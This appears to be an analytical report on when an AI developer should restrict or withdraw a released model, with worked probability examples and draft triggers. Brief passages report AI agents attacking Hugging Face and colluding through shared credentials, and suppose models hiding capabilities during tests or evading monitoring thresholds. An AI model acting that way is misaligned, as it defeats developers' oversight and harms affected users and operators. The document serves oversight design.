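The developer should withdraw the model when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. *L* and *C* have to include everybody's losses, not only the developer's.

The share *r* is easy to overlook. For the PHP flaws, *L* was enormous, but *r* was close to zero because withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would not have undone the discovery. If customers can switch to a fallback system within minutes, *C* is lower, so weaker evidence is enough to justify withdrawal.

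The rule compares withdrawal only with doing nothing. The developer could usually restrict the model instead, and should therefore calculate *p* × *r* × *L* − *C* for each option and choose the one with the highest result.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company checks its model every week for a fault that corrupts customers' records. The fault is present in 0.5% of weeks. The check catches 90% of faults, but it also raises a false alarm in 2% of the weeks without a fault.

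In 10,000 such weeks, 50 would have the fault, and the alarm would catch 45 of them. It would also go off in 199 of the 9,950 weeks without the fault. Only 45 of the 244 alarms would be real, so one alarm gives a *p* of about 18%. Most alarms are false, even though the alarm catches most faults, because the fault is so rare.

If the company does nothing about a real fault, the loss is $1,000 million. Withdrawal costs $50 million and prevents 80% of the loss, while restriction costs $5 million and prevents 50%. The table gives the expected net benefit of each option, in millions of dollars.

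| Evidence | *p* | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet this week | 0.5% | −2.5 | −46.0 |
| A weak sign of trouble | 10% | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| One alarm | 18.4% | 87.2 | 97.5 |
| Two independent alarms | 91.1% | 450.3 | 678.4 |

Restriction is worth its cost when *p* is above 1%, and withdrawal is worth its cost when *p* is above 6.25%. But withdrawal is better than restriction only when *p* is above 15%, because it costs an extra $45 million whether or not the fault is real and averts an extra $300 million only if it is. A developer that compared withdrawal only with doing nothing would withdraw the model when *p* is 10%, even though restricting it would be the better choice.

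After one alarm, withdrawal is the better choice by only about $10 million, so a second check is worthwhile. An alarm is 45 times as likely in a week with the fault as in a week without it (90% divided by 2%), so the first alarm raises the odds of a fault from 1:199 to 45:199. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 45 again, raising *p* to about 91%. If the second check finds nothing, *p* falls to about 2%, and restriction is the better choice. If the second check takes an hour and the damage builds up slowly, the company can restrict the model immediately and decide whether to withdraw it once the result arrives.

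This works only if the two alarms can be wrong for different reasons. Suppose both alarms read the company's activity log, and a software update garbles it. If the first alarm sounds falsely, the second will too, so it adds no information and *p* stays at 18%. If the second alarm repeated only half of the first one's false alarms, *p* would rise to about 29%. Alarms based on customer complaints and on an automatic test of the model's answers are closer to independent. Two monitors that run on the same AI model may share its mistakes.

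### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation depends heavily on the prior, the probability of a fault before any alarm, which nobody knows for a new model. If the true prior were 0.1%, *p* would be about 4% after one alarm, and the company should restrict the model. If it were 2%, *p* would be 48%, and withdrawal would be clearly better. The better choice switches from restriction to withdrawal at a prior of about 0.4%, and no developer can estimate the frequency of a new kind of fault that precisely.

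The decision to restrict the model is much less sensitive to this uncertainty. After one alarm, restricting it is worthwhile for any prior above about 1 in 4,500. This is a good reason to restrict the model after the first alarm and require further evidence before withdrawing it.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss causes a similar problem. If there is a 1% chance that the loss would be $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the average loss nearly doubles, and the probability at which withdrawal beats restriction falls from 15% to 7.5%. If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, almost any alarm seems to justify withdrawal. Multiplying probability by loss no longer helps with such dangers, so a developer should name the event that will make it act, as the 2023 proposal did with its pathogen threshold.

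Clean tests are also weaker evidence against rare faults than they seem. If a fault occurs with probability *f* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs are consistent with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a model that handles a million requests a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs. These limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and attackers will deliberately choose inputs unlike those tested.

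### Repeated checks and independent boards

Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. Suppose they will stop the trial if the difference between patients who got the drug and those who did not is so large that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. If the drug has no effect, researchers who look once have a 5% chance of stopping the trial wrongly. That rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 19% with ten, because at each look a random difference could be large enough to make them stop.

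Trials deal with this by setting a stricter standard for each look. With five looks, limiting the chance of a false alarm to about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall chance at 5%. Another method is to require very strong evidence at the first looks and less towards the end. Trial boards commonly accept weaker evidence to stop a drug that seems harmful than to declare that a drug works.

The weekly alarm in the example has a 65% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year without faults. To bring that down to 5%, the company would have to cut the weekly false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. It would then miss more real faults or catch them later. A developer that monitors its model continuously should therefore decide how many false alarms a year it can tolerate, and use that number to set the threshold for each check.

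In the Covid-19 vaccine trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe, independent safety boards handled the decision. After pausing and investigating a trial, a board could recommend that it restart, stay stopped, or restart slowly with more testing. Unlike the company's staff, the board can usually see who received the vaccine, so it can judge whether a participant's illness was likely to be a coincidence.

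An AI developer could give an outside board access to its activity logs in the same way. The third option, a slow restart, would suit a model well. OpenAI did something similar internally after the Hugging Face attack, when it examined its paused research workloads one at a time and resumed only those it judged safe. Unlike an unapproved vaccine, a released model may already have customers who depend on it, so an AI board would need to meet within hours.

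### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on what a model can do from limits on how much harm it may cause. For example, a capability threshold might be the ability to attack well-protected software, while a risk threshold would limit how much the model may increase the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime.

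Other industries use numerical risk thresholds. American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The two nuclear limits leave a range between them, similar to the range in the worked example where restriction is best.

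Nobody could confirm the aviation figure through flight alone. By the 3/*n* calculation, that would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, or one aircraft flying continuously for about 340,000 years. Engineers instead have to combine evidence about separate parts and backups, and they understand how those parts fail far better than anyone understands how a language model fails.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk limit indirectly. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. It bases most of its decisions on those capabilities because it can measure them more reliably. Setting the limit first makes it harder for managers to accept whatever risk they later face. But having to stay under a limit gives the company an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues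 think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limit.

This advice is stronger for decisions before release than for some decisions afterwards. Once thousands of operators use a model, its developer can count failures directly, so a risk threshold becomes practical for reliability. The developer will still have no rare catastrophes to count, so it has to rely on capability tests for those.

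Most company policies use capability thresholds in if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y or stop. METR noted in August 2024 that every policy it studied used such thresholds. These commitments are useful because people who disagree about when a model will be able to do X can still agree on what to do when it can.

The choice of X matters as much as the promise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Cybersecurity and two other fields qualified. OpenAI put long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in a separate research category, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face displayed both abilities, so the framework had no High or Critical level for much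 of what made them dangerous. An unreliable model in a power grid may gain no new capability, in which case an if-then commitment of this type would not cover the first of the three conditions.

### Indicators that move before the loss

Banks and other large companies watch key risk indicators, numbers that tend to change before a loss occurs. A bank might track the share of borrowers who are a month late, since some of them will later default. For an AI model, the number of jailbreak reports per week could serve the same purpose. A company also needs indicators of whether its safeguards work, such as how long staff take to answer an alert. A three-hour delay is a warning sign even if the alert turns out to be false.

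A good indicator should be hard for the developer to adjust and easy for others to check. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed one that would be hard for others to check. They suggested shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with companies having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and partly on other tests.

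Perplexity is easy to measure during training, so it could be an early sign that a stronger model is coming. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity would be a particularly weak trigger for a released model, because connecting the model to better tools can make it more capable without changing its perplexity.

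### Safety cases that expire

Google DeepMind's release rule already relies on safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents as one way for developers to justify developing or deploying a system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The reference to context makes a safety case useful after release. If the argument depends on the model having no access to live control systems, and a customer then connects it to one, the argument is no longer valid for that use.

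OpenAI adopted part of this approach after the summer's incidents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

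*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes several parts of OpenAI's training guidelines that a withdrawal plan could borrow. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. The run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs when a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

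Individual vetoes would have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o but no power to stop it. A veto is only useful if someone who has one is willing to use it against colleagues who want to proceed. OpenAI also plans to use performance reviews to hold the leader of a run responsible for the run's safety case, though that could encourage the leader to play down problems as well as prevent them.

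The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. For released models, OpenAI has made a looser commitment under EU rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it will reassess at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It will also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Six months is too long for the main check, because open-weight models may catch up with a closed one sooner, and OpenAI added always-on agents to Astra within weeks.

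The EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers to list the conditions that would undermine their case for a model's safety. A developer could turn that list into triggers by writing a response beside each condition. For example, if the claim "ordinary users cannot get a working attack from this model" proved false, the developer would restrict the model's cyber functions that day, without first rebuilding the entire safety case.

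### Three draft triggers

The triggers below are illustrations. No company or regulator has adopted them, and the numbers would have to change with the model and its customers. Each trigger has a lower threshold for restricting the model and a higher one for withdrawing it.

| Part | Failure in critical infrastructure | Agents acting together | Jump in cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Errors by the model on the live systems of infrastructure operators | Unrelated customers' agents using the same leaked credential, counted from network records that agents cannot edit | A working attack that outside testers get from the model through an ordinary account and cannot get from other available tools |
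| Restrict when | One error interrupts an essential service; the developer blocks that type of action for all operators | Three accounts do so within an hour; the developer pauses their agents | The attack works on the current version of widely used software; the developer limits cyber functions to approved defenders |
| Withdraw when | The same type of error occurs at three unrelated operators on one day | Agents continue the attack after the developer has switched off tool use for everybody | Testers can still get such an attack through an ordinary account after the restriction |
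| Who can order it | Any of three duty officers outside the product team | An automatic system for the pause; the security lead on call for anything further | The outside testers for the restriction; the head of safety for withdrawal |
| Deadline | One hour to restrict; four hours to withdraw, moving operators to fallbacks first | Thirty minutes to show that the alarm is false, after which tool use stops for everybody | One day to restrict; three more days to test whether the restriction works |
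| Condition for return | Staff reproduce and repair the error, then record 30,000 clean runs of similar requests | The developer closes the route, and groups of agents do not look for another one in tests | The same testers fail with at least the same budget and a new set of flaws |

### Testing the infrastructure trigger

The threshold of three operators has to rise as the number of operators grows. Suppose each operator's own setup causes a given type of error by chance once in 1,000 days. With 50 operators, three would have that error on the same day less than once a century. With 500, this would happen about five times a year, and the developer would keep withdrawing a sound model. Raising the threshold to five would cut these false alarms to about one every 16 years.

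A developer that wanted to avoid a withdrawal could describe three similar errors as three different types. To prevent this, it should list the types before release and let somebody outside the company settle disputes. A developer might also blame an operator's settings, as Amazon did when Kiro deleted a working environment. That explanation may be correct, but with the one-hour deadline, the restriction applies while people argue about it.

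Operators may avoid reporting because a report could expose them to lawsuits, so their contracts should require them to report. The developer should keep each report confidential until it has checked the facts. A competitor could send false reports to get the model withdrawn, so the duty officer should check the developer's own logs to confirm that the model took the action. If the logs are missing or unclear at the deadline, the restriction should go ahead.

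A report can also go unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did at first. Operators need a telephone number that someone answers at night, and the developer should test it with unannounced calls.

The 30,000 clean runs would suggest that the repaired error occurs in at most about 1 in 10,000 similar requests. That rate may still be too high for an action that could cut power to a city, so the operator should require a person to approve the action.

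### Testing the agent trigger

Shared credentials will sometimes have an innocent explanation. If a popular programming tutorial includes a working sample key, hundreds of beginners may give it to their agents on the same afternoon. Staff could recognise this within 30 minutes and add the key to a list of exceptions. Anyone who can add to that list can disable the trigger, so each addition should need approval from two people and expire after a week.

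Agents or attackers could stay below the threshold by using each credential from only two accounts or by spreading an attack over several hours. A second count over a full week would catch some slow attacks but produce more false alarms. The developer should keep the exact numbers private, since a model might learn them from its training data. An outside reviewer could hold a dated copy to stop the developer from quietly raising them.

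Somebody might also set off the trigger deliberately to take the service away from everyone else. Pausing only the accounts involved limits the disruption at first. The wider stop after 30 minutes is more vulnerable to this, but users would still get ordinary answers. Approved emergency services could keep using tools if their agents ran on a separate system that the suspicious agents could not reach.

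The decision to stop a model is now a bigger problem than the speed of the stop. On 20 September, staff hesitated for more than two hours, whereas OpenAI says its "Control Room" system can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

Staff warnings can also fail because of pressure to release on time. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep the release on schedule. OpenAI said that it takes safety concerns seriously. An automatic stop helps because anyone who wants to keep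 the agents running has to justify doing so. People responsible for the release date should not be able to cancel the stop.

A developer could easily appear to meet the condition for return by counting agents that are not independent as separate tests. If it runs 10,000 agents together and sees no unauthorised contact, it has completed only one clean test if one agent's discovery would have spread to all the others. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 300 separate group tests without such contact to show that it occurs in fewer than 1% of group runs. The tests would also have to include impossible tasks and leftover messages, since those were present when the real agents began to cooperate.

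### Testing the capability trigger

This trigger measures what an ordinary customer can get from a model, because developers already sell models with dangerous cyber skills behind safeguards. Like Anthropic's jailbreak scale, it counts only what the model adds to other tools. Rivals could each cite the other's model to argue that their own adds little, so both the trigger and the scale need to compare a model with the tools available before either rival's release.

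The developer could also hire testers who do not try very hard. Testers paid for only one day would have missed Astra's attack on the browser. The agreement should fix the minimum time and computing budget before release, allow testers to use the best publicly known methods, and let them announce that the trigger has fired, but not publish the attack. A model might also hide its ability during tests, and neither a larger budget nor better testers would reliably reveal that.

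If the testers used a benchmark score instead of a working attack, twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Requiring a second test on different tasks to confirm each alarm would reduce that to about 3%, if the errors were independent. A working attack on real software needs less confirmation because another expert can check it by running it.

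If a trigger allowed more time for complex cases, managers could also avoid a decision by calling a case complex. OpenAI's disclosure process, introduced in 2026, has this kind of exception. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the company publishes straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer. That is reasonable for a public account of an incident, but in the draft trigger, the restriction begins after one day however long the investigation takes.

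The simplest way to defeat the trigger would be not to run the test. A budget cut or a busy launch could delay the test for months without anyone openly breaking a promise. To guard against this, the developer could give each test result an expiry date. If nobody repeated the test within, say, 60 days, everyone except approved defenders would automatically lose access to the model's cyber functions.
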